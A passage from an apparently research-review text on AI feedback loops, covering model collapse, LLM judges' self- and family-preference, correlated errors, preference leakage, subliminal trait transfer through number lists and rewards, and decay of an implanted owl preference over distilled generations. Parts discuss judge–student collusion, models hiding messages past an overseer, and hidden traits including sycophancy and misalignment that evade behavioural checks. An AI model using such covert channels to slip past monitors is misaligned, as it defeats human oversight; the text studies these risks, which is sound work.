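| Model's own text, continued fine-tuning | 55.9 | 63.3 | 68.1 | 71.4 |
| Model's own text, retrained from the base | 55.9 | 62.2 | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| Real articles, continued fine-tuning | 55.9 | 57.3 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| Real articles, retrained from the base | 55.9 | 56.4 | 57.0 | 60.9 |

The first two rows probably differ because continued fine-tuning carries bias forward in both the model and its data. Retraining discards the old model's weights, so only the data carries the bias. Wang and colleagues use the same two sources of bias to explain a different result. They found that, under continued fine-tuning, bias grew faster when the group's share shrank than when they reused the same prompts.

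A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let $b_t$ be the bias of generation $t$, and suppose its successor's training data is more biased by a fixed amount $\delta$. If training moves a model a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards its data, continued fine-tuning gives

$$b_{t+1}=b_t+\lambda\delta$$

and the bias grows by the same amount every round. Retraining from a base model with bias $b_0$ gives

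$$b_{t+1}=(1-\lambda)\,b_0+\lambda\,(b_t+\delta)$$

which levels off at $b_0+\lambda\delta/(1-\lambda)$. The base model pulls every generation back towards the same starting point. The measured bias levelled off under retraining as this predicts, while under continued fine-tuning it kept rising, by less each time.

Most of the increase came from training on the model's own text, not from the simulated feedback. In a test with Llama 2 7B, the right-leaning share rose from 58% to 71% when the researchers reused the same prompts every time. With new prompts, it rose to 74% when the disadvantaged group shrank and to 75% when the group stayed constant, so cutting the group's share did not add to the increase in this test.

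Wang and colleagues measured bias, quality and accuracy, which reflect variety only indirectly. The mix of left- and right-leaning text became less even and the text became less coherent, but variety in ideas and wording could have changed differently. In mathematics, the accuracy gap between easy and hard problems narrowed because accuracy fell overall, so the smaller gap was not an improvement.

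The outcome changed when, in a preliminary experiment, an automatic detector of incoherent text selected the winners and losers for DPO. Over three generations of continued fine-tuning with the same shrinking group, the right-leaning share fell from 63% to 61%, and coherence improved. The detector did not score political leaning, so selection does not necessarily amplify unscored traits.

Selection can still remove variety when the judge's reference is too narrow. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) simulated loops that kept all earlier data. Without selection, the spread of a distribution with many extreme values stayed near its original level of 2.0. When a filter favoured values close to a local reference, the spread fell to about 0.24.

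### Alternating between conflicting preferences

One remedy is to select with judges that want different things. Falahati and colleagues propose choosing the judge at random for every selection, using reward $r_1$ with probability $q$ and reward $r_2$ otherwise. When each choice is among many candidates, one round multiplies the probability of an output $x$ by

$$q\,w_1(x)+(1-q)\,w_2(x),\qquad w_i(x)=e^{r_i(x)}/Z_i$$

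where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the averages of $e^{r_1}$ and $e^{r_2}$ over the current outputs. If the outputs that the first judge likes become rare, $Z_1$ falls and each of them gets a bigger boost. In the extreme case where each judge picks only its own favourites, those of the first judge make up a share $q$ of the next training set, however rare they were before. Averaging the two scores would not have this effect, because it creates a single fixed reward and the loop would concentrate on whatever scores highest under it.

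The theorem requires that the two judges' near-best outputs do not overlap and that the starting model sometimes produces both kinds. All other outputs must lose share in every round. Each judge must also give the other's favourites much lower scores. Let $\kappa_1$ be the most that $e^{r_1}$ can be for one of the second judge's favourites, as a fraction of its value for one of the first judge's own, and define $\kappa_2$ in the same way for the second judge. If $\kappa_1<q<1-\kappa_2$, the long-run share of the first judge's favourites stays between

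$$\frac{q-\kappa_1}{1-\kappa_1}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{q}{1-\kappa_2}$$

When $q=0.3$ and both fractions are 0.1, that is between 22% and 33%. The proof assumes that every new model reproduces the selected data exactly.

Falahati and colleagues also show that, when each judge scores all its favourites equally and gives the other judge's favourites far lower scores, the final mix is a weighted Nash bargaining solution. In game theory, this is the compromise that maximises the product of two parties' gains, with each gain raised to the power of that party's weight. The developer chooses the weights, $q$ and $1-q$, so the fairness of the compromise depends on that choice.

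The theorem guarantees that variety persists between the two groups of favourites, but not within each group. Within a group, a slight preference can still eliminate all but one output, as it can under a single judge.

The experiments ran for 20 to 50 rounds. In a simulation with points on a plane, the model kept two separate clusters when the two judges' ideals were far apart, but collapsed onto a compromise between them when the ideals were less than about 2 units apart.

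On the CIFAR-10 images, each judge rewarded a different class, such as airplanes. The loop ran for 25 rounds. The table gives image quality (FID, lower is better) and the effective number of classes, calculated from the reported entropy in the same way as the effective number of ideas.

| Judges, used equally often | FID | Effective number of classes, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 1.0 |
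| 2 | 77.6 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 64.2 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 44.5 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 35.9 | 5.4 |

The greater variety probably explains part of the improvement in FID, because outputs that cover more classes are closer to a dataset that contains all ten.

The remedy worked only when the two judges had similar influence. With a 40:60 split, the effective number of classes was 2.2, but with a 30:70 split it was 1.0, so the less-used judge's class had almost disappeared. In theory, the 30:70 split would have given about 1.8 if each judge had picked only its own class. In the simplest version of the model, where the fractions $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are equal and each judge scores all its favourites alike, the smaller group survives only if the fraction is below $q/(1-q)$. This limit is 0.43 for a 30:70 split, so the collapse could have happened because the judges moderately rewarded each other's favourites.

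Falahati and colleagues repeated the image experiment with three existing reward models. FID worsened to 60–72 with one reward model, 52–58 with two, and about 44 with all three. These reward models were not designed to conflict, so the method can help even when preferences differ less sharply than the theorem requires.

The language experiment used a small GPT-2-style model for 20 rounds, with one reward for each of two target word counts. Text lengths stayed more varied when the targets were further apart. Length is easy to measure and to design conflicting rewards for, but varied lengths are little evidence that the ideas stayed varied. Judges of stories or advice may agree too closely for the method to work. If several judges prefer the same kind of story, alternating between them has much the same effect as using one.

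## Can a judge and its student drift together without agreeing to?

A judge and its student can drift from the intended goal together because they had similar training, make the same mistakes or share weights. This doesn't require collusion, which usually means secret cooperation at someone else's expense, as when companies fix prices. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a common distinction between explicit collusion, where the parties communicate, and tacit collusion, where they don't. *Colosseum* (2026), which audits teams of AI agents, counts agents as colluding when they coordinate to steer the team towards outcomes that conflict with its stated objective.

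On these definitions, collusion requires coordination. A student would be colluding with its judge if, for example, it put a signal in its answers and the judge rewarded it to advance an aim they shared. A judge that gives high scores to a familiar style is not colluding, even if the effect on the student is the same. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that two systems' decisions can become correlated through a common cause as well as communication, and that it may be hard to attribute intent to simple systems. Blocking hidden messages could stop an agreement, but it would not help with two models that learned the same preferences from the same text.

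### Do judges favour their own answers?

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked their own and one another's answers to medical questions. All eight favoured their own answers, placing them 1.22 positions higher on average than the other judges did. Even the two Qwen models, whose answers came last in the overall ranking, favoured their own.

Some apparent self-preference is really uncertainty. A model that gets a question wrong often cannot tell which of two answers is better, so it will sometimes vote for its own worse answer by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, corrected for this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's equally inferior answer to the same question. If $s(o)$ is the probability that the judge votes for answer $o$ over a fixed competitor, the corrected measure is the average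 of

$$s(o_{\text{own}})-s(o_{\text{other}})$$

On average, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, and about half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests. A panel of three other models decided which answers were inferior.

| Judge's parameters | Votes for its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer |
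|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The larger judges made fewer mistakes in their own favour, but the part of the bias that uncertainty could not explain grew with size. This result comes from one model family on one benchmark, so the trend may not hold elsewhere.

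Researchers disagree about what causes the remaining bias. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found no self-preference on a task without correct answers when judges did not know who had produced the work. Judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own and lower scores to work labelled as another's, whether or not the label was true. In the medical study, however, knowledge of a model's identity did not explain the bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that self-preference was stronger for answers the judge recognised as its own, particularly on coding tasks.

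Judges also favour their relatives. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four open model families compare answers from those families, with no judge rating its own output. The obvious measure, how much more a judge supports its own family than the others, confuses bias with quality. By that measure, Qwen judges looked biased by 16 points and Yi judges not at all, mainly because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst. The researchers instead kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. If $P(j,f)$ is the support that judge family $j$ gives to answers from family $f$, the bias is

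$$P(f,f)-\frac13\sum_{j\ne f}P(j,f)$$

All four families then showed a bias, from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, with an average of 6.7. Familiarity may explain much of it. Judges assigned about twice the probability per token to text from their own family as to text from other families, and controlling for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. That does not prove that familiarity caused the bias.

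Repeated selection would compound this bias, as in the earlier example of predictable stories. If the judge picks its family's style over equally good alternatives 56.7% of the time, that style grows from half of the student's answers to 80% in ten rounds. The student would appear to adapt to the judge, and the judge would approve more and more of its answers, without either deliberately responding to the other.

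A model's family name is only a rough guide to which models it will favour. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models that behaved more like them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. The correlation was weaker but still significant after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

### Shared mistakes

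Models from different developers also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when their developers and designs differed.

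When a judge marks answers by comparing them with its own, shared errors inflate the student's score. Suppose both models are wrong on 15% of questions, and the student is right where the judge is wrong on another 5%. If they give the same wrong answer in 60% of their joint errors, the judge wrongly accepts 9% of the student's answers and wrongly rejects 5%, so it overstates the student's accuracy by 4 points. If they agree only as often as chance would predict, the judge doesn't overstate it. Training on these scores rewards the student for repeating the judge's mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same developer.

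A panel of judges only partly solves this problem, as when Zhou's student learned mistakes that judges from other families also accepted. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. A standard formula for the number of independent judges that would provide as much information gives

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}=\frac{10}{1+9\times0.21}\approx3.5$$

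With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. The dependence was stronger among the accurate frontier judges tested, including those from different providers. When several of them approve a student's answers, they may appear to be coordinating when they are only making the same mistake.

### Students trained on a relative's text

A judge can also favour a student that was not originally related to it, if the student was trained on text from a model related to the judge. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways the model that writes the training data can be related to the judge. The two can be the same model, one can descend from the other through fine-tuning or training on its outputs, or they can belong to the same model family.

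The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, on each set of answers, and had the three large models judge the resulting students against one another. Let $w_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student trained on model $i$'s text. The leakage score for two models is

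$$\frac12\left(\frac{w_{ii}-w_{ij}}{w_{ii}+w_{ij}}+\frac{w_{jj}-w_{ji}}{w_{jj}+w_{ji}}\right)$$

For example, if each judge picks its own student as the winner 61.8% of the time, the score is 23.6%, because the other judge picks that student only 38.2% of the time. The table shows how the score for Mistral students depended on the relationship between the data generator and the judge.

| Author of the training data | Average leakage score |
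|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 22.3% |
| A model from the same family and series | 8.9% |
| A model from the same family but another series | 2.8% |

The second and third rows show that the effect was almost as strong when the text passed through an intermediate model. This matters for developers who train each model partly on its predecessor's answers and later use an older model as the judge.

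These figures all come from comparisons between the GPT and Gemini families. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the scores were close to zero, at −0.1% for Mistral students and 1.7% for Qwen students. The score measures only how far two judges disagree in favour of their own students, so it doesn't detect a preference that both judges share. It also can't show whether both judges are biased or only one. The researchers found positive scores when they compared Gemini with GPT-4o and with Llama, but scores near zero between GPT-4o and Llama, which is the pattern we would expect if Gemini alone favoured its student.

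When asked whether an answer came from their own student, the judges were right 41 to 53% of the time, about as often as by guessing. The answers did carry traces of their source, since a small classifier trained on them could tell the three students apart 82% of the time. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove their style reduced the GPT–Gemini leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting reduced it to 9.8%. The bias was strongest on subjective questions and weakest on questions such as mathematics problems. These results fit a shared preference for a certain style better than an agreement, because a judge cannot knowingly favour a student whose work it does not recognise.

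Leakage also depended on how the student was trained. In a separate test, GPT-4o and Gemini only chose between existing answers, and the student was trained on their choices with DPO. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for students trained to imitate the judges' text. A judge's choices can therefore pass on some of its preferences even when the student isn't trained on anything the judge wrote.

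### When training changes the judge too

If the judge and the student share weights, each update changes both, so training on the judge's scores can also cause scale drift. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), which trains a model on its own checks, calls the extreme case "always-yes collapse", in which the checker approves everything and its scores no longer help the student improve. The paper argues that ordinary training does not favor better answers over a more lenient checker, since both raise the reward. It also notes that the model may be most overconfident about the kinds of answers it produces most easily.

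### A hidden preference in number lists

In these cases, a reader could in principle see what the judge rewards, such as a style or a wrong answer. Researchers studying subliminal learning test whether a model can pass on a trait through data with no apparent connection to it. In earlier experiments, student models picked up a teacher model's favourite animal by imitating lists of numbers the teacher wrote.

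Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether choosing between lists was enough. The student and the judge were separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B. The student, which had no special instructions, wrote five number lists for each prompt. The researchers calculated the judge's probability for each list $y$ twice, once with a prompt saying that it loved a certain animal and once with a neutral prompt, and scored the list by the difference:

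$$\Delta s(y)=\log p(y\mid\text{loves cats})-\log p(y\mid\text{neutral})$$

The highest-scoring list became the winner and the lowest-scoring one the loser. One student trained on these labels, by imitating the winners or with DPO. A second student trained on the same pairs with the labels reversed. The researchers then asked both students to name their favourite of five animals, using about 50 versions of the question. The table shows how much more strongly the first student preferred the target animal than the second did, on the paper's scale.

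| Animal | Imitation, round 1 | Imitation, round 2 | DPO, round 1 | DPO, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.22 | 1.92 | 13.34 | 8.24 |
| Lion | 2.26 | 3.72 | 13.24 | 9.58 |
| Panda | 1.35 | 1.92 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

In the second round, the trained students wrote new lists for the judge to label. The effect grew for all three animals under imitation and shrank for all three under DPO, so the paper's claim that traits strengthen over repeated rounds holds only for imitation. Even under imitation, the growth for cats came entirely from the student with reversed labels, which moved further away from cats. The other student's shift relative to a control was 0.90 in the first round and 0.89 in the second.

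Picking the best and worst of five lists can convey up to $\log_2 20\approx4.3$ bits per prompt, although the paper describes the labels as carrying a single bit per comparison. DPO training used up to 30,000 pairs. The reported margins of error reflect only the number of questions, so they do not show how much the results would vary between training runs.

Subtracting the neutral score also removes the preferences the judge would have had anyway, and an ordinary judge makes no such correction. In a more realistic version, the judge chose which of two lists it preferred. When its only bias came from the prompt, the results were the opposite of what was expected. The student trained on the original labels preferred the target animal more strongly than the student trained on reversed labels on only 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. Judges fine-tuned to have the preference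 gave mixed results.

### Traits carried by scores alone

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* moved closer to ordinary practice by using the judge's full score as a reward. The students were Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, and each judge was usually a copy of the student's base model that had been given a favourite animal by a prompt or fine-tuning. The student wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and its reward was the log probability the judge assigned to the list. The rules prevented the student from writing the animals' names.

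Each run had a partner that began from the same weights but had a judge with a different favourite. If $B$ is how much more probable the student finds "sloth" than "lemur", in logarithms, the transfer is half the difference between the two runs' changes in $B$:

$$S=\tfrac12\,(\Delta B_{\text{sloth judge}}-\Delta B_{\text{lemur judge}})$$

The researchers tried 48 combinations of student, type of judge, type of list and animal pair, and excluded two because the student broke the format too often. They found transfer in 17 of the remaining 46 at a 5% false-discovery rate, meaning that about one in twenty such findings should be a false alarm. The shifts were small. At a typical value of $S=0.035$, the odds between the two animals differed by about 7% between the runs, and the largest difference was about 18%.

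One training step shows why transfer happened in some settings and not others. Let $d(y)$ be half the difference between the two judges' standardised rewards for list $y$, and let $k(y)$ measure how much making that list more probable also raises $B$. For a small learning rate $\eta$, the first step changes $S$ by about

$$\eta\sum_y d(y)\,k(y)$$

The researchers divide the process into four stages, each of which can fail:

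- **Emission:** the judge's preference has to affect its scores. Judges gave higher scores to invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and to number lists with larger or smaller numbers depending on the animal.
- **Absorption:** the lists that the judge favours have to be ones that move the student towards the judge's animal, so $d$ and $k$ have to be positively correlated.
- **Transfer:** the small pushes have to add up over the 80 training steps, although the student's lists change along the way.
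- **Behaviour:** the shift has to reach the answers that the student actually gives.

An intervention confirmed that the trait passed to the students through the difference between the judges' rewards. The researchers divided each reward into a part that the two judges shared and a part that differed. When they removed the differing part, which accounted for only a few per cent of the variation in reward, the trait no longer transferred, although training changed the students as much as before.

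A judge whose prompt said it hated an animal preferred largely the same number lists as one whose prompt said it loved the animal. Much of the effect therefore came from the animal's name being in the prompt, rather than from the stated feeling. At the last stage, sampled answers shifted in only two of the twelve settings where the researchers tested them, and the evidence was weak after correction for the number of tests.

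Transfer also depended on a close match between the judge and the student. The researchers detected no transfer in any setting with judges from the other model family, or in 16 tests with 8-billion-parameter judges, including judges from the student's own family. These judges' scores still showed the preference, but it favoured different lists, so training on them did not move the student in the same direction. These results don't rule out transfer, but any effect was clearly weaker than with a copy of the student's own model.

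Other methods depend less on a match between the models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found small but significant transfer through number lists between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures, although those students imitated the teacher's lists. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used a rule much like the one in Magistrali and colleagues' study to pick 25,000 preference pairs out of 740,000 ordinary ones. Training on them increased sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or misaligned behaviour, and the paper reports that such effects carry over to different student models. Selecting about 3% of a large dataset of meaningful text probably gave the model more ways to influence a student than lists of numbers would.

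### Rude, harsh and persuasive judges

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* also tested traits that a developer would want to keep out of a product. In each pair of runs, one judge was told in its prompt that it liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and the other that it liked polite, gentle or neutral ones. The students still wrote only invented words or numbers. Each of the twelve settings had 40 pairs of runs.

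Six settings showed transfer at the end of training. The student had moved towards the judge's trait in four of them and away from it in two. For example, a judge that liked rudeness made the Qwen student less inclined towards rudeness than its partner when the student wrote numbers, but more inclined towards it for part of training when the student wrote invented words. The largest effect was for harshness. The answers the students would choose changed by at most about one percentage point.

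Measurements of emission and absorption taken before training predicted which settings would show no transfer and which way the others would start to move. They did not always predict where a student would end up, because the number lists it produced changed during training. The two reversals are also evidence against collusion, because the direction of the drift depended on accidental links between number lists and the student's other behaviour rather than on the judge's preference.

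### Several models recycling each other's data

Drift can also spread between students when they train on each other's selected outputs. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) analyse two models that each train on a mix of real data, their own outputs and the other's outputs. People select some of those outputs for each model by the same choice rule that Ferbach and colleagues used, so the mathematics also applies to judges that follow that rule. With enough real data in every round, and under technical assumptions about the models, the pair settles at a single resting point.

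Selecting more data for one model does not always move that resting point the way its judge prefers. In an invented example, selection pushes the warmth of model A's writing up by $\lambda$ and its level of detail down by $\lambda$. Model A also learns from model B, whose warmth has come to depend on how detailed A's writing is, with strength $c$. Once both models settle, A's warmth has changed by

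$$\lambda+c\,(-\lambda)=(1-c)\,\lambda$$

If $c=-0.5$, the coupling increases the effect of selection by half. If $c=0.5$, it halves the effect, and if $c=1.5$, it reverses the effect, so A's judge would reward warmth while the system made A colder. In the paper's own example of a reversal, with a text model and an image model, some deviations grow by a factor of about 1.64 on each pass around the loop at the coupling strength it uses, so the models would never settle at the point where the paper calculates the effect. The reversal does not depend on this instability, since the simpler example settles within a few rounds.

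The researchers also ran the loop with two image generators, one trained on images selected for warm colours and the other on images selected for cool ones. They added 2,000 selected images to the first model's training set of 8,000. This raised its reward when no more than 30% of its synthetic images came from the other model, but lowered it in a setting where the share was higher. The extra images also reduced the proportion of real data from 50% to 40%, which could have contributed. When the two models depended strongly on each other, neither produced images that scored highly on its own colour preference.

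Their test with a small language model provides less evidence about conflicting judges. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B to summarise and another to paraphrase, each using only data for the other's task, and each copy's score on its own task hardly changed. The theory still describes a plausible situation on the open web, where developers may train on text that other companies' models wrote and other companies' judges selected. A developer could see its model drift and blame its own judge when another company's judge had caused the drift.

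### From toy traits to large systems

Much of the evidence that judges share preferences and mistakes with other models comes from large commercial models, so it needs little extrapolation. The problem may get worse as models improve, since their errors become more alike as accuracy rises, and corrected self-preference in Qwen2.5 grew with model size.

The experiments on hidden traits are harder to extend to real training. In the two studies that trained students on a judge's labels or scores, the students had only 1 to 7 billion parameters. The clearest results came from judges that scored text by its probability, while most judges in practice write a verdict or a mark. Real training runs are much longer than 80 steps, so a small effect could build up or other changes could overwhelm it. The trends over two rounds were opposite under two training methods, so we cannot predict from them what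 would happen over ten rounds.

Using a judge built from the student's own model favoured transfer, and this setup is now common. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 both judge their own answers. But such a judge has few traits that the student lacks, so there is less to pass on. Any difference would have to come from the judge's instructions, such as a rubric. In the animal experiments, one prompt was enough to create a difference, so the wording of a rubric could in principle affect a student in ways unrelated to the rubric's criteria. These studies did not test that with a real rubric.

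None of these experiments is evidence of deliberate collusion. The students never saw their judges' prompts and had no opportunity to communicate with them. A more capable pair might be able to use the same channel on purpose. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes a test in which researchers told language models to hide messages in ordinary text. GPT-4, now an old model, got them past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time. Without such instructions, a judge and a student would have to develop a code during training and keep using it as both of them changed.

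## How long does a trait last along a chain of distilled models?

In iterated distillation, a student learns to imitate its teacher's outputs and then becomes the teacher of the next student. Developers do something similar when they train each model partly on its predecessor's answers, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K2.5. In one recent experiment, a preference for owls was still visible after ten generations trained only on lists of numbers, though much weaker than at the start. Whether a trait fades, holds or grows seems to depend mainly on whether each generation starts afresh from the same base model and whether something selects data in the trait's favour every round.

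### Two older expectations

Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, studied a chain in which each model learns its predecessor's predictions for the same inputs. Their models fit a smooth curve to data points, and the curve is a sum of simpler patterns. If $z_k$ is the strength of pattern $k$ in the original data, its strength after the first fit and $t$ rounds of self-distillation is

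$$z_k\prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{d_k}{d_k+c_i}$$

where $d_k$ is large for patterns that the model fits easily and $c_i$ is the amount of smoothing in round $i$. With $c_i$ fixed at 0.05, a pattern with $d_k=1$ keeps 95% of its strength after one fit and 61% after ten. A pattern with $d_k=0.1$ keeps 67% after one fit and 2% after ten.

Much of the noise in the data is in patterns that are hard to fit, so the first rounds can remove it and improve the model. Later rounds remove real structure, so the model underfits. The smoothing also gets stronger as the signal shrinks, until the curve is zero everywhere. Mobahi and colleagues ran chains of more than ten rounds with image classifiers, and accuracy on test images rose and then fell.

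Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analysed people who learn a language from someone who learned it the same way. Each learner has a prior, which is how probable it considers each language before hearing any of it. It hears some data $d$ and picks a language $h$ at random, in proportion to how probable each one is given the data. Suppose the current speaker's language already follows the prior $P(h)$. The data then have overall probability $P(d)$, and the next learner's language follows

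$$\sum_d P(h\mid d)\,P(d)=P(h)$$

so the prior reproduces itself. Griffiths and Kalish show that the chain converges to it from any starting language, provided learners can eventually move from any language to any other. The first speaker's data enter the chain once, while the prior influences every learner.

How fast a trait fades depends on how often copying fails. If a trait disappears with probability $a$ per generation and appears by itself with probability $b$, its long-run frequency is $b/(a+b)$, and the distance from that frequency shrinks by a factor of $1-a-b$ each generation. With $a=10\%$ and $b=0.2\%$, a trait that starts at a frequency of 100% falls to 35% after ten generations and 2.4% after fifty, close to its long-run frequency of 2%.

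Learners who always pick the most probable language can exaggerate the prior. Suppose two languages agree on half of all objects, speakers make mistakes 5% of the time, and each learner hears one example. If the prior gives the first language 60%, learners who choose each language in proportion to its probability end up speaking the first 60% of the time. Learners who always pick the more probable language end up speaking it 95% of the time, because they choose it whenever the example fits both languages equally well.

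When every student is a fresh copy of one base model, the base model acts as the prior, so an implanted trait should fade towards the rate at which the base model already shows it. More data can slow the fading. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, showed that a slight, steady increase in the length of training sessions is enough to sustain a language, much as growing samples can prevent model collapse.

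### An owl preference in lists of numbers

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested such a chain in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, using subliminal learning, the hidden transfer of traits described in the previous section. Cloud and colleagues had shown the effect for a single step of training, mainly with number lists. In their experiments, the teacher and student had to share a base model or behave alike.

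A simplified calculation shows why a shared base helps. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the base model's weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let $J$ describe how small changes in the weights affect the model's output on number lists. A student that starts from the same base and takes one small step towards imitating those lists changes its weights by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

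$$\Delta^\top\big(\eta J^\top J\Delta\big)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

so the student cannot move in the opposite direction to the teacher, whatever the lists are about. Cloud and colleagues proved a related result. It covers only small steps and leaves open how much of the trait a full round of training passes on.

Vo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 question-and-answer pairs in which every answer named owls. This teacher continued 30,000 random number sequences, and a filter kept only outputs made of digits, spaces and a few punctuation marks. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists, trained another fresh copy on that model's lists, and continued this way to generation ten, without training any of these copies on text about owls.

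The researchers asked every generation 20 new questions that called for a choice of animal, three times each, and used a keyword search to count the answers that mentioned owls. A human rater checked 340 answers for a preference for owls and reached the same result as the search every time.

| Chain | Teacher's lists that passed the filter | Mentions, teacher | Generation 1 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
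| Seed 0, fixed in advance | 65.7% | 100% | 53.3% | 20.0% |
| Seed 2, chosen for high retention | 96.5% | 100% | 58.3% | 18.3% |
| Seed 7, chosen for high retention | 86.7% | 100% | 55.0% | 25.0% |
| All three | – | 100% | 55.6% | 21.1% |

The biggest drop in owl mentions came at the first step, when the training data changed from owl text to numbers. After that, each generation had about 10% fewer mentions than the one before, on average, and the decline was slower in the second half of the chain.

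Ten generations are too few to tell whether the preference would eventually disappear. Vo and colleagues fitted one curve in which the preference shrinks by 9% every generation, reaching 3% by generation 30, and another in which it has levelled off at 23% by then. The second fits slightly better, but each generation depends on the one before, so they treat the levelling off only as a possibility. The result by Griffiths and Kalish would favour an eventual return to the base model's rate, which was zero mentions of owls in 300 answers.

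A trait's decline can slow even if there is no floor. By the same logic as in the curve-fitting chains, number lists may transmit some parts of the weight change well and others badly. The badly transmitted parts would disappear in the first few generations, and the parts that remain would survive each step better. This explanation is an inference that the experiment did not test.

### Silent without the system prompt

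All the students were trained with Qwen's default system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's question. When the researchers removed it, the three teachers still mentioned owls in 80% of answers, but generation ten did so in none of 180. Generation one had done so in only 2 of 180, so nearly all of the drop occurred with the first student. With a system prompt that told the model it was ChatGPT, generation ten mentioned owls in 3 of 180 answers. The most likely explanation is that the students had learned to express the preference only in the setting they were trained in.

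An internal probe still detected a change. It measures how far a model's activations (the numbers it computes while reading a question) have moved from the base model's in the direction that owl training moved the teachers' activations. For each chain, the researchers took this direction from the teachers in the other two chains. With the default prompt, generation ten retained 57.5% of the teachers' shift at the layer the paper mainly uses. Without a system prompt, it retained 26 to 29%, and the reading was positive for all 20 questions in all three chains.

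A positive reading alone does not prove that the change concerns owls, because a decoy direction built from two sets of questions about dolphins also gave positive readings. Stronger evidence came from adding a generation-ten student's shift in activations to the untreated base model's activations as that model wrote. At the highest dose reported in the main results, the base model then mentioned owls in 21.1% of answers with the default prompt and 18.9% without one. So the student's activations still contained something that could produce the behaviour, even in a setting where the student never showed it.

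Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, reports a similar split in single models. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice until more than three quarters of the training advice was harmful. But its internal readings shifted steadily as the harmful share rose, and so did its answers when Kaplan switched the reasoning off.

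### The controls and the choice of chains

Vo and colleagues also ran a chain for two generations starting from an untreated copy of the base model. Its probe readings stayed close to zero, and adding its activation shift to the base model produced no mentions of owls. This makes it unlikely that number training alone caused the owl preference.

Another chain began with a teacher whose preference for owls was as strong as the others', but which usually answered the number task with text. Only 1.5% of its answers passed the filter, which left 444 training examples, and the preference did not transfer to its students. The small size of the training set was probably enough to prevent transfer. When the researchers cut the seed 0 data to 444 examples, the first student's rate of owl mentions fell from 36.7% to 3.9% on an older set of questions, where the base model scored 2.5%.

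That failed chain affects how the main result should be read. The researchers trained eight teachers that differed only in random seed, and all eight mentioned owls every time. Yet the share of their lists that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%, with two below 3%. The researchers chose two of the three main chains for high retention, so the figures describe chains in which plenty of data passed the filter and don't estimate the result for a typical teacher. The chain whose seed was fixed in advance gave a similar result, which is somewhat reassuring.

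The experiment also used low-rank adaptation, which trains only a small set of added weights. Vo and colleagues cite other researchers who found that the subliminal effect disappeared when they updated all of a model's weights, so the result may not carry over to full-scale training.

### Traits that show in the text

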